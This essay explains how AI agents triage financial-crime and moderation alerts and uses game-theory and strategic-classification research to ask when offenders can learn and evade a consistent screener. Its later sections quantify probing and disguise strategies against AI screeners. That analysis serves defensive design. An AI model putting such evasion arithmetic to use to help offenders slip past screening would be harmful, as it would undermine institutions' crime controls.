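# AI agents that screen for crime, and offenders who learn how they decide

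## What does an AI agent do when it screens cases?

Triage means sorting a large queue of cases into those to close and those to examine further. Banks, payment firms and online platforms triage transactions, customers and posts every day, and most of what they review turns out to be harmless. Until recently, people did most of this sorting, with some help from software. Many institutions now give part of it to AI agents, which are language-model systems that use tools to gather evidence over several steps and then reach or recommend a decision. Nasdaq Verafin (2026), which sells such agents, reports that more than 650 financial institutions had adopted its agents by June 2026.

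Some of the people whose cases the agent screens are criminals who want their files closed. Triage becomes adversarial when they change their behaviour so that the agent sorts their cases wrongly. How well they can do that depends a good deal on what the agent does, so it helps to follow one case through a bank.

### From alert to report

A customer of an American bank might deposit $9,500 in cash on Monday, $9,200 on Wednesday and $9,700 on Friday. US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and splitting money into smaller deposits to avoid that report is itself a crime, which banks call structuring. A monitoring rule might flag any account with three deposits between $9,000 and $10,000 within a week. This customer's account matches, so the system raises an alert, meaning a case for review.

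The rule is quick and easy to explain to a regulator, but it can't show whether the customer owns a busy restaurant. An interviewee in *AI Forensics Takes Aim at Compliance Gridlock*, an article in the payments trade publication PYMNTS, said of such rules: "They tell you something happened. Then you need investigative capability."

A junior analyst first reviews the alert. The analyst checks the account history, the customer's stated occupation, earlier alerts and colleagues' notes for an ordinary explanation. If there is one, the analyst records it and closes the alert. If not, the analyst passes the alert to a more senior investigator, a step known as escalation. The investigator checks who else pays into the account, where the money goes next and whether the same names appear in other cases. If the activity still looks suspicious, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR) with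 the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, a bureau of the US Treasury. The bank is legally forbidden to tell the customer about the report.

AI agents now work at nearly every step after a rule raises an alert. For first review, Bretton's *What ‘Bank-Grade’ Agentic AI Really Means*, a vendor's account, describes an analyst who used to spend an hour assembling data for each alert and now starts with a prepared summary and linked evidence. For the investigation stage, the banking-technology company FIS and the AI developer Anthropic have announced an agent that collects evidence from a bank's systems when a case opens and compares the activity with known patterns of crime. The companies say in FF News' *FIS Brings Agentic AI to Banking with Anthropic, Starting with Financial Crimes* (2026) that the investigator still makes every decision. The agents in *AI Risk Infrastructure*, from another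 vendor, Unit21, also draft the written narrative for the filing, with human approval as the default setting. Unit21 reports more than 1.5 million alert reviews so far.

A screening agent can follow quite simple steps. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank, 2026) describes an anti-money laundering (AML) agent that checks whether news reports connect a customer with crime. It searches the web for the customer's name, takes the top ten results, extracts the text and cuts it into pieces. For each document, a language model then answers three fixed questions on a scale from 0 to 1: whether this is the right person, how negative the description is, and how risky the activity is. The program averages the answers to each question, and the model uses all of this to produce a final risk score with written reasons. The researchers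 tested the agent on computer scientists, holders of public office, people on regulators' watchlists and people under US sanctions, and average scores rose in that order. They did not test it on anyone who had prepared for the search, for instance by filling the first page of results with flattering articles.

### First National Bank of Omaha

First National Bank of Omaha (FNBO), a Nebraska bank with $34.6 billion in assets, uses two of Nasdaq Verafin's agents. One handles sanctions alerts, which typically arise when a name resembles one on a government's list of banned parties. According to Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Workforce* (2025), the agent consults the analytics behind the alert, the customer's profile and research on the person or company. It then recommends either "Acknowledge", which amounts to closing the alert, or "Review". It gives reasons such as a matching name or a different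 location, according to Nasdaq Verafin's *Agentic AI Ushering in a New Era for Sanctions Compliance* (2025).

The other agent does enhanced due diligence, a closer check that banks periodically make on their riskier customers. It researches the customer, examines the people and firms the customer pays or receives money from, looks for unusual transactions, summarises the notes on file and reviews the risk factors.

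FNBO cut the time it spends on both kinds of work by 50% and could redirect up to 50% more investigator capacity to harder analysis, according to Nasdaq Verafin's *FNBO Seizes the Agentic AI Advantage*. The bank gave a similar account to the trade newspaper American Banker. Crosman's article there, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (2026), reported that agents halve the time needed to research fraud, sanctions and money-laundering alerts. FNBO's fraud team also has a simpler tool that summarises and translates phone calls but does not investigate. It saves 11 to 13 minutes on cases that used to take 30 to 35, according to its vendor, Pindrop, in *How Fraud Assist Brought AI Efficiency to FNBO’s Fraud Case Investigation*. All these figures measure speed, and they come from the bank or its suppliers.

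Most of the evidence on quality comes from David Dawson, the FNBO officer in charge of anti-money-laundering work. He told Nasdaq Verafin that gathering information by hand had given investigators "variable starting points", and that the agents fixed this. In a testimonial on Nasdaq Verafin's product page *Agentic AI Workforce*, he also said that in the bank's quality checks, the agents identify 100% of the cases that need further review. That is impressive, but the bank itself judges which cases need review, so a launderer's file that looks innocent to both the agent and the checker does not count as an error.

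People still review the due-diligence agent's recommendations. In June 2026, Nasdaq Verafin was still announcing automatic closing of sanctions alerts as a feature for the third quarter, so staff presumably closed them at that point. The product page now offers automatic closing as an option, and each bank chooses how much to automate. In *From Automation to Intelligence*, Taylor (2026) describes the usual path for the same company, which is to begin with human sign-off and later let the agent decide the lower-risk cases alone. That makes sense given the workload, but it means that a person may never review an offender who can look low-risk. Even with sign-off, the reviewer works from a file the agent put together, and if the agent left out the one odd payment, the reviewer has little reason to look further.

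### Payment fraud and content moderation

Agents that screen for payment fraud do a similar job but have less time. A criminal who has stolen a firm's bank details can order a debit that looks like an ordinary business payment, with a familiar counterparty and a plausible amount. Nasdaq Verafin sells an agent that handles alerts of this kind on ACH, the US network for transfers between bank accounts. The agent examines the data around the payment and writes up its findings. Williamson's *Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the number of alerts needing a human fell by 40% or more. In Britain, Lloyds runs agents during conversations with customers, where they help with identity checks, transaction analysis and scam scoring while staff make the final decision, according to *Treat an agent like an inside threat* (2026), from the newsletter AI for FIs. The bank also planned a check at the moment of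 payment that looks for warning signs such as a seller with no ratings or a price that is too good to be true. A fraudster facing such a check learns within minutes whether the money arrived.

On a social network or a marketplace, the case is a post, an advert or an account. Classifiers and complaints from other users raise the alert, and a reviewer compares the post with a written policy and then leaves it up, takes it down, limits its reach or passes it to a specialist. An agent can do the first reading here too, checking the account's history and the surrounding thread before it applies the policy. The poster usually learns the result by seeing whether the post is still up, and in the European Union the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give users a reason when they remove something. A spammer who loses an account can often open another very cheaply. Unlike the poster, a bank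 customer cannot legally be told about a SAR, though he may suspect one if the bank starts asking questions or closes his account.

### Why most alerts are false alarms

Suppose a bank has a million customers, of whom 1,000 launder money and 999,000 are innocent. Suppose its monitoring rules are rather good, and in a given month they flag 90% of the launderers and only 2% of the innocent customers. The bank then gets 900 alerts about launderers and 19,980 about innocent customers. Only 4.3% of the 20,880 alerts, or about one in 23, concern a launderer.

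The general formula is

share of alerts that are guilty = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate (how common the crime is), d is the share of guilty cases that the rules flag, and f is the share of innocent cases that they flag. When b is tiny, the innocent crowd swamps everything else. Halving f to 1% still leaves more than nine alerts in ten false. The numbers here are invented, but the complaint is familiar: HKMA's *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), a publication of Hong Kong's banking regulator, recalls that up to 2020 most global banks ran rule-based systems whose many false positives people had to investigate by hand.

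Each false alarm costs money, because someone must show that nothing is wrong and document it. Baran Ozkan, whose company Flagright sells compliance software, estimated the cost at $10 to $30 per false alarm in PYMNTS's *AI Moves Compliance From Detection to Investigation* (2026). At that price, the imaginary bank spends between $200,000 and $600,000 a month on alerts about innocent people. The work is also dull, and tired analysts make uneven decisions. Nasdaq Verafin advertises its product as a solution to this problem in *Agentic Sanctions Analyst*.

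If an agent does the first review and closes four in every five alerts, the human queue drops from 20,880 to about 4,200. If the agent wrongly closes 5% of the guilty cases, it misses 45 out of 900. A bank could reasonably accept that, since overworked people miss cases too. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here, because a reviewer who closed every alert without reading it would be right 96% of the time.

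### What an emergency room does not have to worry about

A triage nurse in a hospital also sorts a long queue quickly, and also makes mistakes. If the nurse's checklist overlooks an unusual kind of heart attack, some patients will go to the waiting room when they should not. But heart attacks do not change their symptoms in response to the checklist. Next year's share of overlooked cases will be about the same as this year's, and many of the overlooked patients will come back sicker, so the hospital has a chance to find out. (Patients do sometimes exaggerate to get seen sooner. The disease doesn't.)

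By contrast, the bank's 45 missed cases can increase if launderers learn how the agent decides. If the agent nearly always closes structuring alerts when the customer's profile says "restaurant", launderers might find out and adopt that disguise. If half of the 900 launderers do so and it always works, the agent will close those 450 cases plus 5% of the rest, about 470 in all. Because the agent itself hasn't changed, it would still catch 95% of the guilty customers in a rerun of last year's cases. The bank also won't learn about the new misses from the launderers, since they have no reason to complain when their cases are closed.

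Raymond Chan, who heads enforcement and anti-money-laundering work at the Hong Kong regulator, writes in the HKMA publication that fraud networks use technology to adapt quickly and that static rules are under growing strain. His proposals include more use of AI, with boards and senior management still responsible for the outcome. But an agent whose decisions follow settled patterns may itself become a static rule that is harder to interpret.

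### Consistent is not the same as predictable

Vendors promote consistency as a selling point. "Every alert is reviewed against the same criteria, every time," as Taylor puts it. This appeals to a bank that has to defend its decisions to an examiner, and it is also fairer to customers. But people tend to confuse two properties here.

A screener is consistent if it gives the same case the same decision every time. Using the same criteria does not guarantee this, since a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. A screener is predictable if an offender can forecast its decisions, which, unlike consistency, also depends on what the offender can see.

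A screener can be consistent or predictable without being both. Suppose a bank applies a secret formula to account numbers to choose which accounts get extra review. The same account always gets the same answer, but nobody without the formula can guess it. A reviewer who closes small transfers nine times out of ten and escalates the rest on a whim is inconsistent but still fairly predictable. An offender who bets on closure will be right nine times out of ten, which is good odds for most crimes.

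Consistency does help offenders learn how the screener decides with fewer tests. They can probe, which means submitting cases to learn from the responses. If the agent is perfectly consistent, an offender whose test deposit goes through knows that the next identical one will too. If the screener closes such cases only half the time, one success shows very little, and four in a row will happen by luck one time in sixteen. This assumes that the offender can see the outcome and that the next case looks the same to the agent, neither of which is certain in a bank.

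Consistency also makes blind spots possible. A missed case is any guilty case that the screener closes, while a blind spot is a kind of guilty case that it reliably closes. If the 45 missed cases are all restaurants, they show a pattern that someone could copy, which they wouldn't if they were scattered at random. Because hundreds of institutions buy agents from the same supplier, someone who finds a blind spot at one bank might be able to use it at another, unless differences in the banks' settings and data prevent it.

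### The question in five steps

The worry that an agent's consistency becomes a weakness is really a chain of claims, and all of them have to hold:

1. The agent is consistent: it treats similar cases alike, including the ones it gets wrong.
2. Offenders can learn its habits from what they are able to observe.
3. They do learn them, which takes effort and some risk of getting caught while probing.
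4. They profit, in that more crime gets through, or the same crime costs them less, after allowing for what the learning cost.
5. The institution does not notice, or notices too late to matter.

Each claim between the first and the last needs checking. Someone who gives each step a four-in-five chance, given the steps before it, should give the whole chain only about a one-in-three chance. The steps also fail for different reasons. A habit may be learnable, but criminals may not bother to learn it because a nearby bank has weaker controls. Or offenders may learn it and succeed for a month, until the bank notices the unusual run of restaurants and changes the agent's instructions, so they have to start probing again.

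## When does being predictable help the offender?

Being able to predict a screener's decisions doesn't always help an offender. Some enforcers announce where they will look because the announcement deters people. Simple models from economics and computer science help explain when predictability hurts the enforcer. The oldest is the inspection game, in which an inspector can't check everything and an offender decides whether to risk being caught.

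### The inspection game

Say an offender gains 10 if a crime gets through and loses 30 if an inspector catches him. (The units could be thousands of dollars, with some allowance for prison.) If p is the chance of inspection, and an inspection always uncovers the crime, then on average the crime brings him

10 × (1 − p) − 30 × p = 10 − 40p

This is positive when p is below 25%. Above that, a sensible offender gives up. In general, the threshold is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss, so raising the loss from 30 to 90 would lower it to 10%.

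Now suppose the offender has two channels, such as cash deposits and wire transfers, and the bank has enough staff to inspect only one of them each day. If the bank always inspects cash, the offender sends a wire and collects the full 10. If the bank tosses a coin every morning to choose which channel to inspect, it needs no extra staff, but each channel has a 50% chance of inspection and the offender can expect to lose 10 on either.

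Even if the bank published its full policy, including how it uses the coin, the offender would still lose 10 on average because he wouldn't know today's result, so that result is all the bank has to hide.

*Optimal Auditing, Insurance, and Redistribution* (Mookherjee and Png, 1989) supports this use of chance with a mathematical model of a tax authority that has to pay for every audit. It finds that, in very general circumstances, the authority should audit some returns at random and reward taxpayers whose audited returns are truthful. Auditing at random saves money, since in the game above, inspecting everyone costs almost four times as much as inspecting 26% and deters no more crime. The reward also helps, because it makes honesty pay more. If an honest person received 10 for passing an inspection, the chance of inspection needed to deter crime would fall from 25% to 20%.

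The inspector has to keep inspecting even after the policy has deterred crime. But if nobody commits crimes any more, inspections cost money and find nothing, so a manager may quietly stop them. Pollrich (2017), in *Mediated audits*, points out that random policies are especially hard to enforce because outsiders can barely tell whether the auditor is following them. A bank that promised to inspect 26% of cases but inspected only 10% would look much the same from outside for a long time.

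If the bank can't commit to an inspection rate, some crime remains. Suppose an inspection costs the bank 1 and prevents a loss of 20 when the case is guilty. Inspecting is then worthwhile only if at least 5% of cases are guilty. If crime is rarer than that, the bank inspects less, and if it inspects fewer than 25% of cases, offenders return. In equilibrium, 5% of cases are guilty and the bank inspects 25% of all cases. A bank that could commit to a slightly higher rate would deter everyone.

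### When it pays to announce

Random inspection works less well when the inspector has too many channels to cover. If a bank has five channels, can inspect only one, and picks evenly among them, each has a 20% chance of inspection. An offender can then expect to gain 2 on any channel, so the bank deters nobody. If the bank picks at random among only three channels, the chance for each of those rises to 33% and the offender can expect to lose about 3 there, but the other two channels are never inspected.

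This is an improvement only if some offenders cannot switch channels. If each offender can use only one channel, and they are evenly distributed, crime stops on three of the five channels. If everyone can move freely, they all move to the two open channels and the bank has achieved nothing. The bank also has to let offenders know about the concentration, since anyone who still believes the chance is 20% will go ahead.

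Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, used speeding drivers as a metaphor to work out how much schools should reveal about an exam. The best policy depends on how hard it is to learn and to monitor learning. For pupils who find learning hard, it is best to announce exactly what the exam will require. These pupils resemble the offenders who face a 20% chance of being checked on each of five channels. If the exam could cover anything on the syllabus, the chance of being tested on any one part is too small to make them study it.

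*A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2010) gives a starker example. In a town of 100 people, half would never commit a crime, and the other half would commit one unless they were certain of getting caught. The police can check 50 people but can't tell the two kinds apart. If they check people at random, everyone has a 50% chance of being checked, which deters nobody, and 50 people commit crimes. Suppose instead that half the town has brown eyes and half has blue, that eye colour is unrelated to crime, and that the police announce they will check all the brown-eyed people and only them. Then only the 25 blue-eyed would-be criminals offend, so crime falls by half with the same number of checks.

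This works because a 50% chance did not deter people and a 100% chance did, so it was better to subject some people to the 100% chance. The advantage disappears if each extra bit of policing deters fewer people than the one before. Eeckhout and colleagues show that the police should then treat everyone alike. They also show that the police never need more than two levels of intensity.

Their real-world case comes from the Belgian province of East Flanders, where police announced radar checks in advance. The data cover 6.5 million cars and 206,146 speeding tickets between 2000 and 2003. Drivers knew which stretch of road the police might monitor and in which six-hour period, but the police usually hid the radar machine so that drivers wouldn't brake beside it and then speed up again. They also kept a second machine in reserve for unannounced checks elsewhere. The police therefore benefited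 from being predictable about the broad allocation of checks while keeping the details unpredictable.

A bank could do something similar by announcing that it examines every cluster of cash deposits just under the reporting limit, without revealing how it weighs the evidence. But Eeckhout and colleagues state explicitly that the theory of crackdowns holds only if offenders can't easily change groups. Offenders can change banks or payment methods much more easily than they can change a trait like eye colour.

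### Dressing up for the screener

Screening agents do more than decide where to look. They also read the details of each case, and the person behind the case can alter some of those details. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game between a "Jury", which publishes a rule for sorting people, and a "Contestant", who studies the rule and may change how he looks before the Jury applies it. A person with true features x chooses the features x′ to show so as to make this as large as possible:

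f(x′) − c(x, x′)

Here f(x′) is what the rule gives to someone who shows x′, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and c(x, x′) is the cost of showing x′ when one's true features are x. Someone who would fail undisguised will therefore disguise himself if he can pass at a cost below 1, the value of a pass. The Jury aims to classify him correctly based on x, his features before any disguise.

One example is a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books at home, because that number predicts success. Once parents know the school uses this number, they can fill an attic with books that nobody reads, and the prediction stops being accurate.

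If faking is costly enough, the Jury can publish its rule without losing accuracy. Braverman and Garg (2020), in *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification*, give an example in which people have scores from 1 to 100 and those with 50 or more deserve to pass. Passing is worth 1, and each point of faking costs one third. If the Jury sets the cut-off at 50, people with 48 and 49 will fake their way up to it. If it sets the cut-off at 52, a person with 49 would need three points, which cost as much as passing is worth, so they don't fake. People with 50 and 51 need fewer points, so they do. Now exactly the people who deserve to pass do, even though everyone knows the rule. But those with 50 and 51 have to exaggerate to get a pass they already deserved.

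This stops working when faking costs less. If each point costs one hundredth instead of one third, a person with a score of 1 can reach 100 for 0.99, so no cut-off separates one person from another.

This means a bank should trust some facts in a customer's file more than others. Anyone can write "restaurant" on a form, but several years of payments to suppliers, staff and the tax office are expensive to fake, because the easiest way to produce them is to run a restaurant. The deterrent depends on how that cost compares with what the offender stands to gain, so a launderer with $10 million to move may be willing to buy a restaurant.

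Some disguises also defeat the purpose of the crime. Hardt and colleagues mention a spammer who can get past a filter by removing a link to malicious software, but then his message is pointless. They tested their approach on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, using rough estimates of the revenue a spammer would lose from each change. In their experiments, the approach beat a standard classifier even when those estimates were quite wrong and only a little gaming took place.

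Finding the best possible rule is much harder. Hardt and colleagues have an efficient method for cases where each appearance has its own price, as with books, and the cost of changing from one to another depends on the difference in price. For costs in general, they prove that even getting close to the best rule is intractable, meaning that no efficient method exists unless a standard assumption of computer science is wrong. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that it is also hard to find a rule that no small change would improve. These results concern the worst case, and a bank can use a rule that is good but not the best. But they make it hard to believe a vendor who promises that an agent is already proof against gaming.

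### Adding noise, or checking the claims

Suppose that half of a bank's customers are innocent and half are launderers, that passing the bank's screening is worth 1 to a customer, and that a launderer must give up 0.5 to look innocent. (These proportions are unrealistic for a bank, but they simplify the arithmetic.) Any fixed rule gets half the cases wrong. If the bank passes everyone, it passes the launderers, and if it passes nobody, it fails the innocent. If it passes only those who look innocent, every launderer gives up 0.5 to look innocent and passes too.

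Braverman and Garg's solution for this set-up is to pass everyone who looks innocent and half of those who look guilty, chosen by coin toss. A disguise then raises a launderer's chance of passing from 50% to 100%. That gain is worth 0.5, exactly what the disguise costs, and the model assumes that people don't bother when they only break even. So nobody uses a disguise, and the bank is right about all the innocent customers and half the launderers. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%.

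Once the launderers have stopped disguising themselves, the bank can see who they are, so it is tempted to abandon its randomised rule and fail them all. It would then get every case right, but only until the launderers noticed and went back to their disguises. Braverman and Garg prove that, under their assumptions about costs, this temptation arises whenever a randomised rule beats the best fixed one. They suggest blurring the evidence instead, so that the decision-maker applies a fixed rule to a noisy version of the facts. In the same example this also gives 75%, and it is easier to keep up because the decision-maker can't act on information it never received.

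A bank could hardly use the coin in this form, because it has a duty to report activity that it suspects, and some laws require that identical applicants get identical treatment. A more practical way to make disguise unprofitable is to examine some of the innocent-looking cases more deeply. If a deep check always detects the disguise, and the bank applies it to half of the people who look innocent, a disguise works only half the time. It is then worth 0.5, which again equals its cost. This takes more staff time, but the bank never has to approve a customer it believes to be guilty.

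In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) develop this idea for several kinds of evidence at once. They argue that a screener whose only tool is a published rule has to give an easily faked signal less weight or drop it, which hurts the honest people whom the signal would have helped. An audit can make the signal usable again.

In the paper's example, earning a real credential lowers a rejected loan applicant's payoff by 0.6, faking an income lowers it by 0.3, and overstating assets lowers it by 0.2. Acceptance adds 1 and getting caught subtracts 1, so an applicant who is caught ends up 2 worse off than one who succeeds. A 5% audit rate therefore lowers the expected payoff from either fake by another 0.1. Overstating assets then lowers the payoff by 0.3 in all, which is still the smallest reduction of the three. With a 40% audit rate, the extra reduction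 is 0.8, so the applicant earns the credential instead.

Unlike that applicant, launderers have no honest way to get what they want, so their only alternative to faking is to give up. With the same numbers, a 20% audit rate is enough to stop applicants who could earn the credential from faking it, but stopping those who can't earn it takes a rate of 40%. Audit rates that keep ordinary customers honest may therefore be far too low to deter professional criminals.

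More checking isn't always better, because audits accuse some innocent people. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that the best audit rate for society is the lowest one that deters faking. Since offenders respond only to the chance of detection multiplied by the stakes, rare checks with harsh penalties can deter them as well as frequent checks with mild ones. An institution that isn't harmed by its false accusations will prefer rare checks with harsh penalties, even though society is better off with the milder approach.

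### Learning a secret rule

The offenders in these models usually know the rule from the start. A bank keeps its rule secret, but Hardt and colleagues call secrecy "not a robust solution", because rules leak and outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. They do accept that some rules may need secrecy to work well.

How hard a rule is to work out depends above all on how complicated it is. Suppose a rule has one cut-off that could lie in any of 100 positions. An offender can test the middle to learn which half contains the cut-off, then test the middle of that half, and so on. Each yes or no halves the range, so seven answers are always enough, since 2 to the power of 7 is 128, which is more than 100. An offender who stays well on the safe side needs fewer, because three answers narrow the range to at most 13 positions.

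Real filters weigh thousands of features. In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) introduced the problem of an adversary who can send test cases to a filter and see only whether it blocks them. The adversary wants a version of his message that gets through with as few changes as possible, which takes much less knowledge than reconstructing the whole filter. Their method uses pairs of messages that differ in a single feature. If the filter blocks one and not the other, that feature matters.

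They tested the method on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. The median number of test messages it needed ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000, depending on the filter and on the list of words the adversary could use, and the worst case took more than six million. In more than half of the successful runs, the message it found needed at most 17% more changes than the best possible one. The method could not start in 16% of the runs against one filter and 28% against the other, because it could not find a first word that mattered.

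A launderer can't test a bank's screening with 9,000 deposits the way a spammer can send 9,000 messages to a test mailbox. This gives banks some protection, but less than it seems, because Lowd and Meek designed their method to be easy to analyse and say that an adversary who knows the field could succeed with far fewer tests. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein, Huang and colleagues, 2010) later extended their result to filters for which either the accepted cases or the rejected ones form a single region without dents or holes. An AI agent's decisions may not form such a region, so a guarantee for these simple filters doesn't automatically apply to the agent.

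Vorobeychik and Li (2014), in *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, prove more generally that if a defender can efficiently learn a rule from examples, an adversary who sees enough of the rule's decisions can efficiently learn it too. The defender's method can find the rule in messy real data, so the adversary can use the same method on the defender's decisions, which follow the rule exactly. The difficulty for the adversary is getting enough decisions, because an offender sees only a few cases while a bank sees all of its own.

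They also asked whether a defender can make its decisions harder to learn by switching at random between two rules. Switching helps only where the rules disagree. If they disagree on 10% of cases and the defender picks one by coin toss each time, an observer's best guess will still be wrong in 5% of all cases, however many decisions he sees. But two very accurate rules must agree on nearly everything, so switching between them hides very little. To confuse the adversary more, the defender has to include a less accurate rule. In their models, switching usually helps against highly targeted attacks, but against indiscriminate ones the defender mostly does better by always using the more accurate rule.

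### What noise does to the arithmetic

Random errors make a rule slower to learn. In the earlier example of a single cut-off with 100 possible positions, suppose that one answer in ten is wrong. Information theory gives a lower limit on how many answers an offender needs to find the cut-off with near certainty. Picking one position out of 100 takes log₂(100), or 6.64, bits of information. A reliable yes or no supplies one bit, but an answer that is wrong 10% of the time supplies only 0.53. Dividing 6.64 by 0.53 gives 12.5, so the limit is about 13 answers, compared with seven when every answer is reliable. Practical methods need somewhat more.

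| Share of answers that are wrong | Answers needed, at least |
|---|---|
| None | 7 |
| 10% | 13 |
| 20% | 24 |
| 30% | 56 |
| 40% | 229 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

Noise therefore seriously hinders the offender only when there is a lot of it. But a bank that creates the noise by deciding at random makes its own screening less reliable too. To force an offender to make 56 probes this way, it would have to decide three cases in ten against its own judgement.

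The bank gives up much less if it decides accurately but keeps its decisions hard to read. The numbers in the table depend on how well the offender can see the decision, and the bank can decide every case correctly while the offender misreads three responses in ten. In money laundering, this takes almost no effort from the bank, because a deposit usually goes through whether the bank closes the alert or files a secret SAR. The offender may therefore count a deposit as a success when it led the bank to report him to the authorities.

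The table also assumes that each answer has an independent chance of being wrong. If an agent's errors vary randomly between runs, an offender can repeat the same test and go with the most common answer. Repeating the test doesn't help him find the cut-off if the agent makes the same error every time. But if that error is in his favour, he doesn't need the cut-off, because he can keep using the case that got through.

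### What a probe costs

An offender who fails a test may lose the account he used and need a new identity to open another, so testing can involve more than the effort considered so far. Responses can take weeks, and he can't always tell what caused them. A bank may close an account because of the test deposit, because of something the customer did last year, or because it has stopped serving his type of business. Each test also leaves a record, so a series of them can become evidence.

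Failures are a particular problem for an offender who wants to learn quickly. Repeatedly halving the range means failing about half the tests, so finding one cut-off among 100 possible values might lose the offender three or four accounts. An offender who can risk only one failure has to start at the safe end and move up one step at a time, which could take 99 tests.

We can use the inspection game's numbers to estimate when learning is worthwhile for the offender. Suppose each probe requires a new account that costs 1 and carries a 5% risk of arrest, with the same loss of 30 as before. An offender who needs seven probes has a 70% chance of completing them and loses about 15 on average during the search. If he completes them, he has a blind spot that always works, and each crime gains him 10. Since he may be arrested before then, he must plan at least three crimes to come out ahead on average.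 If he needs 13 probes, his chance of completing them falls to 51%, his average loss rises to about 24, and he must plan at least five crimes.

If a bank changed its rule after every second crime, even the shorter search would therefore not be worthwhile. But offenders can share what they learn, so only one of them has to probe the rule. Ten offenders who do this need only three crimes in total, and none if an insider describes the rule to them.

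### Four conditions

On these models, offenders can exploit a screener's consistency when four conditions hold:

1. They can see the screener's response, soon enough and clearly enough to connect it with the case they submitted.
2. Probes are cheap, counting lost accounts, delay and the risk of arrest.
3. Disguise is cheap compared with what the crime brings in.
4. The rule stays the same long enough for them to use what they have learned.

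The absence of just one of these conditions can be enough to protect the institution. An offender may know that a bank trusts businesses with five years of payroll records, but find that such records cost more than his crime is worth. Another may have an excellent disguise ready but no way to find out which disguise the bank trusts. The conditions can also make up for one another to some extent. A very large prize can justify expensive probes, and a rule that changes every month is still worth learning if the offender gets an answer in minutes.

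Institutions differ most on the first two conditions. A spammer on a social network can run many tests, while a launderer gets little feedback from a bank and risks much more with each attempt. The bank also has some control over the other two conditions, since it can verify the claims that are easiest to fake and change its agent's instructions. If it leaves the agent unchanged for two years, offenders have time to recover the cost of even a slow and expensive search.

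Offenders can also end up in a blind spot without learning how the agent decides or disguising what they do. Suppose 500 launderers happen to use restaurants, whose alerts the agent always closes, and another 500 use car washes, where the bank catches half of the remaining launderers each month. If the agent's rule stays the same for three months, only about 62 of the car-wash launderers will remain, and those using restaurants will make up 89% of the launderers still in business.

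## Do offenders learn an enforcer's routine?

The offenders in these models work out their chances of being caught and act on them, but real offenders may not pay that much attention. Ordinary crime records can't show whether they do, because police send more patrols to places where crime is rising, so patrols and crime go up together. Two teams of economists avoided this problem by setting enforcers' routines at random, one working with fish inspectors in Chile and the other with traffic police in the Indian state of Rajasthan.

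### Fish markets in Chile

Every September, Chile bans the fishing and sale of Pacific hake, a cheap and popular fish that reproduces that month. In September 2015, the national fisheries service, Sernapesca, sent inspectors to street markets to enforce the ban. A vendor caught selling hake lost the fish and faced a $200 fine, about two weeks' earnings. *Slippery Fish* (Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak, 2022) describes what happened when the researchers chose the inspection schedule.

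Chilean fish vendors move between markets in groups. A group might sell in one neighbourhood on Sundays and Wednesdays and in another on Tuesdays and Fridays. The researchers call such a group a circuit, and they studied 106 circuits in five central regions, excluding the capital. They randomly assigned 83 circuits to receive inspections and 23 to receive none. Inspections followed a predictable schedule, such as Mondays and Wednesdays at nine, for 39 circuits, and changed days from week to week for the other 44. The researchers planned two visits a week for 34 of the inspected circuits and one for the other 49. In some areas Sernapesca also ran an information campaign, using letters, flyers and posters to ask people not to buy hake during the ban.

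The researchers measured the results with mystery shoppers, because inspectors' records would miss vendors who had learned to fool inspectors. They trained 29 shoppers who looked like typical customers, mostly women between 40 and 50. The shoppers made about 900 visits to stalls that September and asked for hake even when they couldn't see any. They did not know which markets had inspections, and the inspectors did not know about the study. Asking how much hake a vendor had in stock would have raised suspicion, so the results show how many stalls would sell hake but not how much they sold.

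Sales dropped a great deal even in the comparison circuits, which had neither inspections nor the campaign. The share of stalls selling hake there fell by 36 percentage points during the ban. Circuits with inspections saw a further fall, which depended on the schedule:

| Inspection schedule | Further fall in the share of stalls selling hake |
|---|---|
| Unpredictable | 19 points |
| Predictable | 6 points |
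| Once a week | 16 points |
| Twice a week | 7 points |

The 6-point fall under predictable visits is small enough to be chance. The gap between unpredictable and predictable visits probably isn't chance, because a gap at least that large would turn up only about 4% of the time if predictability made no difference (p = 0.036). For frequency, the figure is 28% (p = 0.28), so the experiment gives only weak evidence that rarer visits work better. The paper's abstract still presents both results as findings, and VoxDev's *Catch and release* (2021), an interview page about the study, leads with the frequency result.

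The inspectors also made fewer visits than the researchers had planned. Circuits assigned to inspections received an average of 2.5 visits over the month, and nearly a third received none. Among the circuits with a predictable weekly visit, those that inspectors reached at all got only about two visits each, which made the timetable hard to learn.

Vendors could more easily learn which of their markets inspectors had visited. In the second half of the month, they shifted their sales towards weekdays on which no inspector had come. This evidence is only suggestive, because inspectors chose the market within each circuit partly for their own convenience. Vendors had also sold less on the uninspected weekdays earlier in the month, which makes the shift harder to interpret.

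### How a visit can teach

Gonzalez-Lira and Mobarak explain the results with a model in which each inspection has two effects. It makes the vendor expect more inspections, which discourages her from selling, but it also shows her how inspectors work, which helps her evade them.

She starts with a guess about how often inspectors come, and she holds it as firmly as if she had already seen *a* visits in *n* days. After *t* more days and *Y* more visits, she puts the chance of a visit on any day at

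q = (a + Y) / (n + t)

Each day she can then sell openly, sell in disguise or not sell hake at all. On average, these choices bring her

open sale: v − F × q

disguised sale: v − F × q × (1 − g) − c

no sale: 0

Here v is her gain from selling, F is the fine, c is the cost of the disguise and g is the chance that the disguise fools an inspector. In the model, g rises with every visit, whether or not she was selling hake that day.

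Suppose she gains 10 from a day's sales, the fine is 100 and a disguise costs 1. At first she believes inspectors come on one day in 20. Selling openly then brings her 10 − 5 = 5 a day on average, so she does. Over the next five days she sees two visits, and her estimate rises to 3/25, or 12%. Selling openly would now lose her 2 a day on average, and she doesn't yet know a disguise that works, so she stops.

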